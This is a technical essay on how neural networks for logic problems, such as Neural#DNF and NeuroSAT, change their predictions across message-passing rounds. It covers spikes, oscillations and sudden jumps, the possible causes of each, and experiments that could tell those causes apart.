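$$\sum_{k=1}^{j} (-1)^{k+1} S_k \ \ge\ P \ \text{ for odd } j, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{j} (-1)^{k+1} S_k \ \le\ P \ \text{ for even } j.$$

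A network that added one term of inclusion–exclusion per round would alternate between estimates that are too high and too low (or exactly right, as for B). The swings become much larger with more clauses. For 30 clauses of three literals each, with no variable in common, the count is 0.98, but the first four partial sums are 3.75, −3.05, 4.88 and −1.81. The full calculation has more than a billion terms.

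Neural#DNF was trained on formulas with up to 3,750 clauses and can output only probabilities, so it can't be following this series term by term. If it does correct a naive sum, it must use some shortcut, perhaps a single factor like KLM's. Abboud and colleagues do not propose a specific shortcut, so the interpretation is rather imprecise. Almost any fall from a high estimate to a correct one could fit it.

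### What can reach the "or" node in each round

The four printed equations determine which facts about a formula can affect the output after a given number of rounds, whatever the weights.

In round 1, every literal in formulas A, B and C sends the same message, because each has probability 0.5. Every clause receives two of these messages, so all the clause nodes reach the same state. The "or" node then adds three identical messages in each formula, so its state and the output must be the same for A, B and C, although the counts are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.578. In general, the output after round 1 can depend on the clause probabilities, and therefore on the naive sum, but not on which variables the clauses share.

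**Round 2.** At the end of round 1, each literal received a message from every clause that contains it, so its state can depend on the number of those clauses. In formula A, x2 and x3 each occur in two clauses, and x1 and x4 in one. During round 2, this information passes to the clause nodes and then to the "or" node. Replacing each literal with its number of occurrences gives (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 1) for A; (2, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) for B; and (1, 1) three times for C, so the three outputs can differ.

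Information about clashes between opposite literals doesn't reach the "or" node until round 3. In formula B, the clauses (x1 and x2) and (not-x1 and x3) can't both be true. But the message x1 got from not-x1 in round 1 reflected only not-x1's starting state, which is its probability. The message x1 receives at the end of round 2 is the first that can reflect the clauses containing not-x1.

A fourth formula shows what the delay costs. Take D:

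(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4) or (x1 and x5).

D has no opposite literals, but it has the same pattern of occurrences as B. The network must therefore give B and D the same output after round 1 and after round 2, while the counts are 0.75 and 0.531.

Some overlaps can't affect the output in any round. Arrange six variables in a ring, with one clause for each pair of neighbours:

(x1 and x2) or (x2 and x3) or … or (x6 and x1).

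The six variables can also be split into two rings of three, again with a clause for each pair of neighbours. In both formulas, every literal in use occurs in two clauses, and every clause contains two such literals. All nodes of the same kind therefore receive the same messages in every round, so the network can't distinguish the formulas. But their counts differ, at 0.719 and 0.75. The formulas have the same $S_1$ and $S_2$ and first differ at $S_3$, because all three clauses of a small ring are true whenever its three variables are true. The correction the network has learned therefore can't be exact for all formulas.

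This timetable conflicts with the explanation of the spike. In the main text, Abboud and colleagues say that overlaps first have an effect in round 3. In the appendix, they write that the literals' messages update the clause nodes in round 1 and that the clauses first send the "or" node something meaningful in round 2. The printed equations put both effects one round earlier, with shared literals first having an effect in round 2 and the "or" node getting its first meaningful update in round 1.

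Both of their statements would be right if all nodes updated at once, each using its neighbours' states from the previous round. Everything would then arrive one round later:

| First round in which the output can depend on | Printed equations | All nodes updating at once |
|---|---|---|
| clause probabilities | 1 | 2 |
| literals that clauses share | 2 | 3 |
| clashes between opposite literals | 3 | 4 |

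If all nodes update at once, the explanation works fairly well. In round 1, the output could depend only on the number of clauses, which might explain why the estimates start low for all 21 formulas. Clause probabilities would become available in round 2 and could produce the jump. Shared literals would become available in round 3, when the correction could begin.

The explanation loses most of its support under the printed equations. The clause probabilities are available in round 1, yet the estimates are still low, so missing data can't be the reason for the low start. The arrival of the literals' messages also can't explain a climb that continues after round 1. If the peak comes in round 3, the network has already had information about shared literals for a full round, and it has information about clashes in time for the peak. It may still compute a naive sum first, but because of its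 training rather than a lack of other information.

In Abboud's thesis, as in the printed equations, the layers communicate in sequence, which the thesis contrasts with the parallel updates usual in such networks. But the thesis also repeats the claim that two rounds allow only one full pass through the three layers, which fits parallel updates. The code may well update the nodes in a different order from the equations, and the explanation of the spike depends on which order the network actually used.

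### Networks with 2 and 32 rounds

Abboud and colleagues support their interpretation with the results of their 2-round network. They also trained a 32-round network. The first two columns of figures below are for the ordinary test set, and the last is for 116 larger formulas with 15,000 variables, three times as many as any in training.

| Rounds | Within 0.02 | Within 0.10 | Larger formulas, within 0.10 |
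|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.08% | 91.36% | 79.31% |
| 8 | 87.37% | 99.95% | 94.83% |
| 32 | 87.32% | 99.83% | 87.93% |

They argue that a network with 2 rounds can't capture overlaps, so it can make only naive guesses. The thesis adds that these guesses will very likely be too high.

A 2-round network with no information about overlaps would not necessarily output the naive sum. Suppose its training set contained formulas A, B and C in equal numbers, and it had to give all three the same answer. Because the loss is the squared error of the log-count, the best answer would be the geometric mean of the three counts, which is 0.60. The naive sum of 0.75 would give a higher loss, so training would move the output away from it.

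The accuracy of the 2-round network is poor evidence about the 8-round network's intermediate predictions, because only the 2-round network has to produce its final answer by round 2.

The premise is also doubtful under the printed equations, because the output can already depend on shared literals after two rounds, and a 2-round network would have been trained to use them.

The overall percentages also don't show where the two networks differ. The naive sum, capped at 1, is already a good estimate when the sum is small or large. For many small, independent clauses, it is within 0.02 of the count whenever the uncapped sum is below about 0.2 or above about 3.9. In 15 of the test set's 29 combinations of clause length and relative clause number, the clauses have 13 or more literals and the counts are near 0. A program that always outputs 0 would be right on nearly all of these formulas, and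 so would the capped naive sum.

As a rough calculation, if the combinations are equally common and both networks get all the long-clause formulas right, the 2-round network is within 0.02 on about 42% of the remaining formulas and the 8-round network on about 74%. The additional rounds therefore matter more than the overall figures suggest. This supports the view that the later rounds improve the estimates for formulas whose solutions are hard to count, but it doesn't show that they do so by removing overlaps from a naive sum. Comparing the errors of the 2-round network with those of a capped naive sum, formula by formula, would help test that explanation. If the errors are unrelated, "naive guesses" is the wrong description even for the smaller network.

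The 32-round network matches the 8-round one on formulas of familiar sizes but does slightly but consistently worse on larger ones. At 10,000 variables, it gets 326 of 348 formulas right, compared with 338 for the 8-round network. At 15,000 variables, it gets 102 of 116 right, compared with 110. Abboud and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, meaning that the network learned a procedure too closely adapted to its training formulas.

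If the network had learned a general method that keeps correcting an estimate until it needs no more correction, extra rounds should not make the estimate worse. The result for large formulas is mild evidence against this, although it comes from a separately trained network. The trajectory of the 32-round network would be more informative. If it also spiked in round 3, that would suggest that the arrival of particular data causes the spike. A spike around round 12, in proportion to the longer run, would more likely come from a schedule the network learned for its training length.

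### Measurements that would test the interpretation

Abboud and colleagues published the trained weights, the data and the code, which has an option for the number of rounds. Running the network for 1, 2, 3 and more rounds on the same formula gives its intermediate predictions directly.

The order of updates is the easiest thing to settle, by running formulas A and C with all probabilities at 0.5. If their outputs first differ by more than rounding error in round 2, the nodes update in the printed order. If that happens in round 3, they all update at once. The estimates themselves would mean little, since both formulas are far smaller than any in training, but the test depends only on the round in which the outputs first differ. Random weights would work as well.

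The next step is to compare the height of the spike with the naive sum and the independence estimate, both of which can be computed exactly for every test formula. The comparison should leave out formulas with a naive sum above 1, where the head's limit hides the difference. It should also hold the true count fixed. All of these quantities rise together, so a spike that only tracked the final answer would correlate with the naive sum too. If the interpretation is right, among formulas with the same count, those with a higher naive sum should have a higher spike.

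A more direct test uses formulas built to have the same naive sum but different overlaps, at roughly the sizes the network knows. For example, take 19 clauses of five literals each, with every variable at probability 0.5. The naive sum is then 19/32, or 0.594, and the count depends on how the clauses are related:

| Relation between the 19 clauses | Variables | Count |
|---|---|---|
| all share one literal and nothing else | 77 | 0.353 |
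| no variable in common | 95 | 0.453 |
| no two can be true together | 31 | 0.594 |

(To build the last one, draw a yes/no decision tree five levels deep with a different variable at each of its 31 branching points. Each clause is one path from the top to the bottom.)

If the network computes a naive sum and then removes overlaps, all three trajectories should peak near 0.59. The first should then fall by about 0.24, the second by about 0.14, and the third not at all. The third formula is the most informative because it has no overlaps, so a spike above 0.59 followed by a fall would mean the network overshoots for some other reason. If the second formula never gets above 0.45, the network is probably starting from something like the independence estimate. The test could be repeated with many random formulas of each type, since a single one might happen to suit the network.

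All of this would still show only that the outputs follow the naive sum. To test whether the fall depends on information about overlaps, one can block the messages from clauses to literals. The clause nodes get this information only through the literals, which receive it in the last part of each round. If the estimate then stays at the naive sum, the fall needs those messages. However, the network was not trained with these messages blocked, so a strange result would be hard to interpret.

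The same measurements would also suit later neural counters. Much of this work deals with CNF formulas, for which even an approximate weighted count is NP-hard. *Attn-JGNN* (2025) describes one such system, BPNN by Kuck and colleagues, which combines a neural network with belief propagation, an older algorithm in which nodes exchange estimated probabilities. BPNN's rounds would be easier to interpret than those of Neural#DNF because we could compare them with belief propagation.

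However, the reported comparisons concern accuracy at the end of a run. *NSNet* (2022), which presents another counter based on belief propagation, runs plain belief propagation for 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 rounds and measures its overall error. The network in *Graph Neural Networks for Propositional Model Counting* (2022) also gives its answer after a fixed number of rounds. No one seems to have published these later counters' round-by-round estimates, so the 21 formulas from 2020 are still the main evidence on how a neural counter reaches its answer.

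## Other causes of spikes, reversals and oscillations

Consider the sequence

$$x_t = 0.5 + 0.25 \times (-0.25)^t.$$

Its first three values are 0.75, 0.4375 and 0.516. Inclusion–exclusion for formula A of the previous section gives 0.75, 0.4375 and 0.5, and on a plot the two would look almost the same. But the sequence has nothing to do with overlaps. It comes from repeating the rule

$$x_{t+1} = 0.625 - 0.25\,x_t,$$

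which replaces any error with one a quarter as large on the other side of 0.5. The constant 0.625 already fixes the answer, and the sequence only rings around it.

A second formula helps distinguish the two processes. Formula C has a count of 0.578, and its inclusion–exclusion partial sums are 0.75, 0.5625 and 0.578. A process that starts at 0.75 and oscillates around 0.578 in the same way as before gives 0.75, 0.535 and 0.589. Changing the starting value also helps distinguish them. Starting from 0.3, the rule above gives 0.55 and then 0.4875, whereas inclusion–exclusion has no starting value.

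### Ringing around a fixed point

Close to a fixed point $z^*$, almost any smooth update f behaves like such a rule. Let J be the matrix that describes how each number in the new state responds to a small change in each number of the old one. Then

$$z_{t+1} - z^* \approx J\,(z_t - z^*).$$

Along an eigenvector of J, each round multiplies the displacement from the fixed point by the eigenvalue λ. If λ is between 0 and 1, the approach is smooth. If λ is between −1 and 0, the displacement shrinks but changes sign every round. A complex pair with magnitude below 1 gives an inward spiral, so a prediction can rise and fall over several rounds before it settles. If the magnitude is 1 or more, the displacement doesn't shrink.

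Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, saw this in FPRM, a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly to puzzles. On some inputs its state kept moving within a small region and never converged. Their remedy is damping, which moves the state only part of the way in each round:

$$z_{t+1} = \eta f(z_t) + (1-\eta)\,z_t, \qquad 0 < \eta < 1.$$

Damping changes λ to 1 − η(1 − λ). With λ = −1.1 the swings grow by 10% a round, but η = 0.5 changes λ to −0.05, and the swings die out almost at once. Movahedi and colleagues prove that a small enough η gives convergence near the fixed point whenever every eigenvalue has a real part below 1. Damping does not move the fixed points, because a state that f leaves unchanged is also unchanged by the mixture. In the opening example, η = 0.5 gives 0.75, 0.594 and 0.535, with no undershoot.

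One can check for ringing by damping the trained network, which means mixing old and new states in every round. If the reversal disappears and the final answer stays the same, the reversal was probably ringing.

If damping makes the final answer worse, the result is harder to interpret. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) studied FPRM, whose state flips from side to side near a solution, and HRM, a network with a fast and a slow module, whose state spirals. When they removed the oscillating part of the state once, close to the solution, the network settled sooner, by about as much as predicted from J, and gave the same answer. In FPRM, removing the slow oscillation shortened settling time by about a quarter. But when they kept suppressing the alternation before the answer had stabilized, accuracy fell. An early oscillation can therefore be part of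 the computation even if a late one in the same network isn't, so it's worth repeating the check with damping that starts in different rounds.

### Evidence that returns around a loop

The best-understood failures of message passing occur in belief propagation. Each node holds a belief, an estimated probability for each of its possible values, and updates it using its neighbours' messages. A message from node i to node j combines everything i has received except what came from j. Bouttier, Jardri and Denève (2024), in *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, explain that this exclusion stops a message from going straight back to its sender and being counted twice. On a tree, which has no loops, the final beliefs are exact. On a loop, evidence can travel around to its source and be counted again as if it were new.

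Suppose A, B and C are variables with values 0 or 1, connected in a triangle. Each edge favours equal values over unequal ones by 9 to 1. Only A has any evidence, which makes its probability of being 1 equal to 0.7. B and C add no information, so 0.7 is the correct answer. If all messages update at the same time, belief propagation gives:

| Rounds | Belief that A is 1 |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.70 |
| 3–5 | 0.84 |
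| 6–8 | 0.88 |
| 9–11 | 0.90 |

The belief starts out correct and gets worse every third round, because A's evidence takes three rounds to travel around the loop's three edges. It settles at 0.902.

Weiss (1997), in *Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops*, explains this by unrolling the loop into a long chain in which A's evidence occurs again and again. The loopy belief is the correct answer for that chain. For a single loop of two-valued nodes, he also shows how to recover the correct probability p from the final belief b. Let q be the ratio, with its sign, by which the changes in a message shrink from one lap to the next. Then

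$$p = \frac{b + q\,(1-b)}{1+q}.$$

In the triangle, q approaches 0.336, and b = 0.902 gives p = 0.70. The error is larger when the messages settle more slowly. In Weiss's simulation of a four-node loop, the beliefs were overconfident but on the correct side of 0.5, as his theory guarantees for nodes in the loop. When he attached three more nodes outside the loop, the belief at one of them was on the wrong side.

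No such formula exists for networks with many loops. *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (Murphy, Weiss and Jordan, 2013; first presented in 1999) tested belief propagation on four networks with loops of various sizes. Belief propagation always converged on two small artificial networks and on ALARM, a network for monitoring intensive-care patients. Convergence took about 9 to 15 rounds on average, and the beliefs were close to the exact ones. The fourth, QMR-DT, is a medical network with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. In all four patient cases tested on it, nearly every belief jumped back and forth between two quite different values.

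The diseases in QMR-DT have very low prior probabilities, typically around one in a thousand. When Murphy and colleagues gave a small artificial network low priors, it oscillated too, and when they gave QMR-DT random priors between 0 and 1, all four cases converged, so the size of QMR-DT was not the cause. The same graph can therefore settle or oscillate depending on the numbers attached to it, and a steady trajectory on one set of inputs doesn't rule out oscillation on another.

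Two simple repairs for the oscillations failed. The average of the two values was a poor estimate because the correct probability was usually not near the middle and sometimes lay outside the interval between them. Damping, called "momentum" in the paper, made three of the four cases converge, but several of the resulting beliefs were far from correct.

Loops also disrupt belief propagation more as a graph gets denser. On random nine-node graphs, Bouttier and colleagues found that belief propagation did fairly well when each possible edge was present with probability 0.2. At 0.3 and above, it did badly on at least some graphs because it didn't converge. A version they trained with adjustable factors to cancel part of the returning evidence did well even on fully connected graphs. A trained neural network might learn a similar cancellation, in which case an early estimate could be high because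 it included returning evidence, then fall as the network cancelled that evidence.

Running the network on inputs without loops is the obvious way to check whether loops cause a rise. For the formula-counting network, these inputs are formulas in which every variable occurs only once, because two clauses that share a variable form a loop through that variable and the "or" node. The naive sum is still too high for loop-free formulas such as formula C, but a rise to it can't come from evidence going around a loop because there are no loops.

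Even on a tree, these patterns could come from information echoing between two neighbours. Most graph networks don't exclude the receiver's own message, so a node's information can come back from its neighbour two rounds later. *Non-backtracking Graph Neural Networks* (2023) removes this redundancy by keeping a separate state for each direction of each edge. In an ordinary network, the loop-free check can rule out only longer loops as the cause.

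### Updates at the same time

Suppose x and y both start at 0, and each round replaces x with 1 − y and y with 1 − x. If both update at the same time, the pair alternates between (0, 0) and (1, 1) forever. If x updates first and y then uses the new x, the pair becomes (1, 0) and stays there.

Damping also ends the oscillation, but at a different point. With η = 0.5, the pair moves to (0.5, 0.5) and stays there. Both results are fixed points of the original rule. Damping preserves fixed points, but we can't tell from this which one a run will reach.

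Something similar could happen in the formula-counting network. Even in the printed equations, where the layers update in turn, x and not-x update at the same time, each using the other's old state. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so each may learn to move towards one minus the other. One could test this by updating all the positive literals first, then updating the negated ones using the new states. If an alternation with a period of two rounds disappears, simultaneous updating was probably part of the cause.

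The order of message updates can affect whether belief propagation converges. In *Residual Belief Propagation*, first published in 2006, Elidan, McGraw and Koller (2012) compared update schedules on random 11×11 grids. Updating messages one at a time in turn converged on more grids than updating them all at once, and always updating the message that would change most converged on more still. They also tested eight networks for predicting which proteins interact, each with about 30,000 variables. The largest-change rule converged on seven of these, while simultaneous updates and the simpler sequential schedules converged on none.

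Elidan and colleagues conjecture that simultaneous updates let contradictory signals from different parts of a network keep overturning each other. A trained network has adapted to one update order, so changing the order may make its answers worse for unrelated reasons. It's therefore safest to check only whether the alternation disappears and to ignore small changes in the predictions.

### Memory that overshoots

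A network can also overshoot because it carries over part of its last movement. Park and Rusch built a network, QRR, that does this deliberately. In simplified form, with y for the estimate and p for the latest change,

$$p_t = \beta\,p_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,(\text{proposal}_t - y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + p_t.$$

Let β be 0.5, let the estimate start at 0 with no previous movement, and let the proposal be exactly right, at 0.5, in every round:

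| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.5 | 0.469 |

The estimate starts low, peaks in round 3 and then falls, the same shape that Abboud and colleagues found. No step of this process adds up clauses or removes overlaps.

Neural#DNF has no explicit term like this, but its LSTM units could have the same effect. An LSTM keeps a memory c, and trained gates decide what fraction f of the old content to keep and what fraction i of the new content g to add:

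$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t.$$

If the memory keeps its old content while the clauses keep sending messages that push the estimate up, the memory can overshoot the right level before the other nodes respond to the new value. Such memory can still improve accuracy. Park and Rusch's network reached 97.9% accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme with momentum, but only 87.8% when trained without it.

Changing the starting state helps to identify this cause. In the example, an estimate that starts at 1 goes to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.375, so it now undershoots. For the formula-counting network, one could run a formula with high variable probabilities, then run it again with lower ones, starting the clause and "or" nodes from their final states and LSTM memories in the first run. The literals must keep their usual starting states, which contain the new probabilities. A dip below the count would point to carried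 memory, and a rise to the naive sum would favour the counting interpretation. A wild result would be weak evidence for either, since the network never started from such states in training.

### An output head that misreads early states

If training applied the loss only after the last round, the head may misread earlier states. Imagine a state with two numbers. The first, a, is an estimate that stays at 0.5. The second, b, rises with each round from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and finally to 1. The head outputs

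$$a + w\,(1-b).$$

In the last round, b is 1 and the second term vanishes, so the loss does not constrain w. The estimate in the state never changes, but the predictions do. If w happens to be 0.5, they are 0.75, 0.625 and 0.563, which looks like an overestimate and its correction. If w is −0.5, they are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.438, which looks like a gradual build-up.

A separate probe for each round would recover the constant 0.5 here. On a real network, a flat probe curve next to a swinging head curve suggests that the head is responsible, though the probe may have computed the answer itself. A good second check is to train the same design several times from different random weights. Training doesn't fix the sign of w, so a shape that comes from the head should vary between the copies, and a spike that appears in all of them needs another explanation.

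### Late information and too many rounds

Some reversals are correct responses to information that has just entered a node's receptive field. Information also travels one step per round in belief propagation, according to *Linearized and Single-Pass Belief Propagation* (2014). If nearby evidence favours one answer and more distant evidence favours another, the belief should reverse when the distant evidence arrives. The drop from 5 to 3 in the Bellman–Ford example happens for the same reason.

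The round in which the reversal happens should then depend on how many links the information has to cross. If a town is added to the road from A to D without changing the road's total length, the drop comes in round 4 instead of round 3. Damping can weaken the first response but can't change when it happens, because a damped round uses the same messages. In the formula-counting network, the "or" node is directly connected to every clause, so a clause can't be moved further away. The earlier comparison of formulas A and C is the equivalent test, since it shows when information about shared literals arrives.

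Predictions can also start to go wrong when a network runs for more rounds than it did in training. Like NeuroSAT, the recurrent networks in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) solved harder problems when they ran for more rounds. But *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) showed that some of these networks collapse if they run for too long, a failure known as overthinking. Giving the networks the original input again in every round often removed the problem, and they then seemed to converge to a fixed point.

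Newer designs still have this problem. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), transformers that repeat their layers needed extra rounds to answer questions with more steps than any in training, but too many rounds made them worse. Varying the number of rounds during training slowed the decline. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) links such failures to instability. Many of the models settled into a constant cycle, while the unstable ones drifted and failed when run for more rounds than in training.

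Running extra rounds also shows whether ringing dies out or becomes a lasting cycle. One can confirm that a drift depends on the training length by training copies of the network with different numbers of rounds and checking whether the decline starts at a different round. The spike in the formula-counting network can't have this cause, because the spike occurs within the first three of the eight rounds used in training.

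A prediction should sometimes keep changing. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that a fixed point is the wrong target for a network that has to keep advancing a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change at every step.

### Choosing a check

If a problem has several solutions, a reversal may also be a move from one candidate to another. In *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024) ran a simplified NeuroSAT from different random starting states and often got different solutions to the same formula. With one start it solved 80% of the satisfiable test formulas with 40 variables, and with 32 starts it solved 89%. On Sudokus written as formulas, the share solved rose from 17.5% to 47%. If a reversal occurs from only some starting states, it can't be a necessary step in solving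 the problem. Even a reversal that occurs from all of them could be ringing, because Murphy and colleagues found that the starting messages hardly affected belief propagation.

Extra rounds and new inputs are the best checks to start with, because they don't change the network's update. Damping and a new update order do change it, so the network may fail only because it wasn't trained that way. Causes can also occur together. For example, returning evidence can make J's eigenvalues larger, and damping would then reduce the ringing but not the double counting. Comparing inputs that differ only in the suspected cause can separate the causes. A test for an echo could compare two problems with the same answer and the same number of nodes, only one of which has a loop.

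| Cause | Signature | Check |
|---|---|---|
| ringing around a fixed point | shrinking swings or a spiral | damping; the swings fade and the answer stays |
| evidence returning around a loop | growing overconfidence, often in steps of the loop's length | loop-free inputs |
| simultaneous updates | alternation between two values | update the nodes in turn |
| overshoot from memory | passes the answer in its direction of travel | start on the other side of the answer |
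| head untrained on early states | head's curve swings, probe's curve is flat | a probe for each round; retrained copies |
| late arrival of information | reversal in a round set by distance | matched inputs with a different distance |
| drift past the trained rounds | good answers that later decay | more rounds; copies trained for other lengths |
| competing solutions | reversals differ between runs | different starting states |

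## Satisfiability: a flat output followed by a sudden jump

On a formula it solves, NeuroSAT weakly predicts "unsatisfiable" for many rounds, then switches to a confident "satisfiable" and stays there. Its trajectory has no spike like the one in the counting network. Later studies of its states suggest that it finds the solution more gradually than the sudden switch implies. The way Selsam and colleagues trained the network explains much of the flat stretch before the switch.

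### One bit of training signal

All literal nodes start with the same learned vector, and all clause nodes start with another. In each round the clauses update first, then the literals, each of which also reads the state of its negation. After 26 rounds, the output head gives each literal a number, its vote, and the mean vote y determines the prediction:

$$P(\text{satisfiable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}$$

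The only training label is whether the formula is satisfiable. The network never sees a solution.

Selsam and colleagues generated formulas in pairs to keep the network from relying on crude statistics, such as the number of clauses per variable. They added random clauses, averaging a little over four literals each, until a classical solver showed that the formula was unsatisfiable. They then negated one literal in the last clause to get a satisfiable partner. A formula with 40 variables has almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literal occurrences, and the two formulas in a pair differ in only one of those occurrences.

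Here is a tiny pair of this kind:

| | Clauses |
|---|---|
| U (unsatisfiable) | (x or y), (not-x or y), (x or not-y), (not-x or not-y) |
| S (satisfiable) | (x or y), (not-x or y), (x or not-y), (not-x or y) |

Every assignment violates exactly one clause of U. S is satisfied only when both variables are true. A random assignment violates one clause on average in either formula, so guessing doesn't distinguish them.

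In U, all four literals occupy equivalent positions in the graph, so NeuroSAT must give them identical states in every round. In S, y occurs in three clauses and not-y in one, so their states can differ after round 1. But x and not-x each occur in two clauses, so their states are still the same after round 1. They can first differ in round 2, because not-x shares both its clauses with y, while x shares one of its clauses with not-y.

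### The vote maps

Selsam and colleagues plotted every literal's vote over 24 rounds for a satisfiable formula with 20 variables. For several rounds, almost all votes are slightly negative. A few scattered votes then turn positive, but too few to move the mean. Suddenly all the votes become strongly positive, then stop changing.

The votes follow much the same pattern on other satisfiable formulas that the network classifies correctly. When its final answer is "unsatisfiable", the votes don't jump and stay slightly negative throughout the run, so the network never predicts "unsatisfiable" with confidence.

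On new formulas with 40 variables, the results were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| correct answers overall | 85% |
| correct on unsatisfiable formulas | 96% |
| correct on satisfiable formulas | 73% |
| satisfiable formulas with a decoded solution | 70% |

Half the formulas are satisfiable, so by these figures an answer of "satisfiable" is right about 95% of the time and an answer of "unsatisfiable" about 78%.

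After the jump, most variables have one vote clearly higher than the other, so the votes seem to encode a truth value for each. In the plotted example, these values satisfy the formula. In general, though, the votes encode a solution only when the head happens to preserve a difference in the states.

To decode the states themselves, Selsam and colleagues divided the final literal states into two clusters with centres $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. A variable x belongs to the first group if

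$$\|h_x-\Delta_1\|^2 + \|h_{\text{not-}x}-\Delta_2\|^2 < \|h_x-\Delta_2\|^2 + \|h_{\text{not-}x}-\Delta_1\|^2.$$

Setting the first group to true and the rest to false gives one candidate assignment, and the reverse gives the other. One of the two satisfied the formula in 70% of the satisfiable cases, close to the 73% that the network correctly classified as satisfiable. Forty variables have about a trillion possible assignments, so two guesses would almost never succeed unless the states already contained the solution.

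The procedure also works on formulas larger than those used in training. On satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, NeuroSAT solved under 10% after 26 rounds and 25% after 104. Selsam and colleagues then translated graph problems, such as colouring a graph with a few colours, into 4,888 satisfiable formulas, and could decode solutions for 85% of them after 512 rounds. Survey propagation, a relative of belief propagation designed for satisfiability, solved none of them on its own, which suggests that NeuroSAT hadn't simply learned to approximate it.

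### The same design without the jump

Selsam and colleagues trained the same architecture on formulas in which every unsatisfiable example contained one of three small contradictions, each three to nine clauses long. This version, NeuroUNSAT, classified all the test formulas correctly. Its votes became strongly negative when a contradiction was present, the reverse of NeuroSAT's behaviour. In 98% of test cases, the literals in the contradiction formed their own cluster. Selsam and colleagues saw no evidence that the network had learned a general method for proving unsatisfiability, and think it may have memorized the three patterns.

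They trained another version to predict, for each literal, whether some solution makes it true. Its predictions were reasonable within a few rounds, with no visible jump. They describe this experiment in only a few sentences, without plots. Still, the same design lost the jump under a different training goal, so neither message passing nor satisfiability by itself produces it.

### Vectors that separate into two groups

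The clusters reminded Hůla and colleagues of semidefinite relaxation, a classical way to approximate hard yes/no problems with continuous ones. It starts by giving each variable the value 1 or −1, along with a reference value t that stands for "true". The variable x is true if x = t. The expression

$$1 - \frac{1-tx}{2}\cdot\frac{1-ty}{2} = \frac{3 + tx + ty - xy}{4}$$

then equals 1 if the clause (x or y) is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. Adding up such expressions gives the number of satisfied clauses. Maximizing this sum over values of 1 and −1 is still hard. The relaxation replaces every value with a vector of length 1 and every product with a dot product, which makes the maximum easy to compute. At the end, one rounds the vectors back to truth values, for example by making x true if its dot product with t is positive.

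For the pair above, the sums are

$$\text{U: } 3, \qquad \text{S: } 3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{y} + \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}).$$

If the three vectors start at right angles to one another, both sums are 3. In S, turning y towards t and x towards y raises the sum to 4, the number of clauses. The vectors for not-x and not-y then point the opposite way, so the literals form two groups. In U, the sum is 3 wherever the vectors point, so they have no tendency to group. Similarly, clusters form in NeuroSAT if the network finds a solution and not otherwise.

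Hůla and colleagues tested the resemblance on their simplified NeuroSAT with random starting states. Its states have 16 numbers instead of 128, and it has no separate message networks. They trained it on small formulas with few rounds, then gradually increased the formula size and the number of rounds. It reached 85% accuracy in 34 minutes, while a public implementation of the original took more than five hours.

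Random starts also remove a limitation of the original NeuroSAT, which gives literals in equivalent positions the same state in every round. In the formula (x or y) and (not-x or not-y), x and not-x are in equivalent positions, so the original's states cannot represent either of the two solutions.

For the main test, Hůla and colleagues used several hundred random formulas with two literals per clause. After every round, they rescaled the literal states and used them to compute the sum above. The sum rose over the rounds but stopped below the maximum that a semidefinite solver found. When they ran a solver from the network's final states, most of the gap closed. They show the changes for one formula, where the dot products with t changed most.

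The network has no reference vector t of its own, so Hůla and colleagues used the average state of the literals that ended up true. This weakens the test because that average comes from the end of the run, so the sum partly measures how close the states are to their final positions. Almost any procedure that ends with a good assignment would tend to raise the sum. A stricter test would check whether the states move in the direction that raises the sum fastest. Hůla and colleagues acknowledge that the exact mechanism is still unknown.

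The network also seems to do more than optimize this kind of sum. On formulas with longer clauses, optimizing the vectors directly for a generalized version of the sum, without a network, classified about 65% of formulas correctly, compared with 85% for the network trained on yes/no labels.

In one of two other experiments on the states, they removed the voting layer and classified formulas only by how cleanly the states split into two clusters. Accuracy was again 85%, so the output seems to reflect little beyond the quality of the split.

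In the other experiment, they looked at formulas the network had failed to solve. From 16 random starts, it solved 4,442 of 5,000 satisfiable formulas. For the remaining 558, they fixed the variables whose states were close to the typical "true" or "false" state, simplified the formula and ran the network again. This solved another 274. With 32 starts and no fixed variables, the network solved only 4,457 in total, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. Many of the fixed values must have belonged to a real solution, even though the run that produced them had failed.

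### Support and single flips

WalkSAT is a classical search method that works with one complete assignment at a time. It picks a violated clause at random, flips the value of one of its variables, and repeats. The flip always repairs the chosen clause but may break others. It breaks each clause in which the variable's literal was the only true one, and the number of such clauses is called the variable's support.

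For formula S, the four assignments look like this:

| x | y | Violated clauses | Support of x | Support of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| false | true | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| true | false | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| true | true | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Starting with both variables false, WalkSAT has to repair (x or y). Flipping x would break two clauses and flipping y only one, so a version that favors variables with low support flips y. This violates (x or not-y), but x now has no support, so flipping it breaks nothing and solves the formula. Basic WalkSAT chooses the variable at random and may take longer.

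In *Concept Learning in the Wild*, Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for such quantities in the original NeuroSAT. They ran it for 500 rounds on formulas with three literals per clause and 500 to 2,000 variables, far more than the 40 used in training. Around 90% of the variation in the states lies along a single direction. The sign of a literal's position along this direction gives it a truth value after every round. On random formulas near the limit of satisfiability, a literal and its negation had the same sign for only about 3% of variables.

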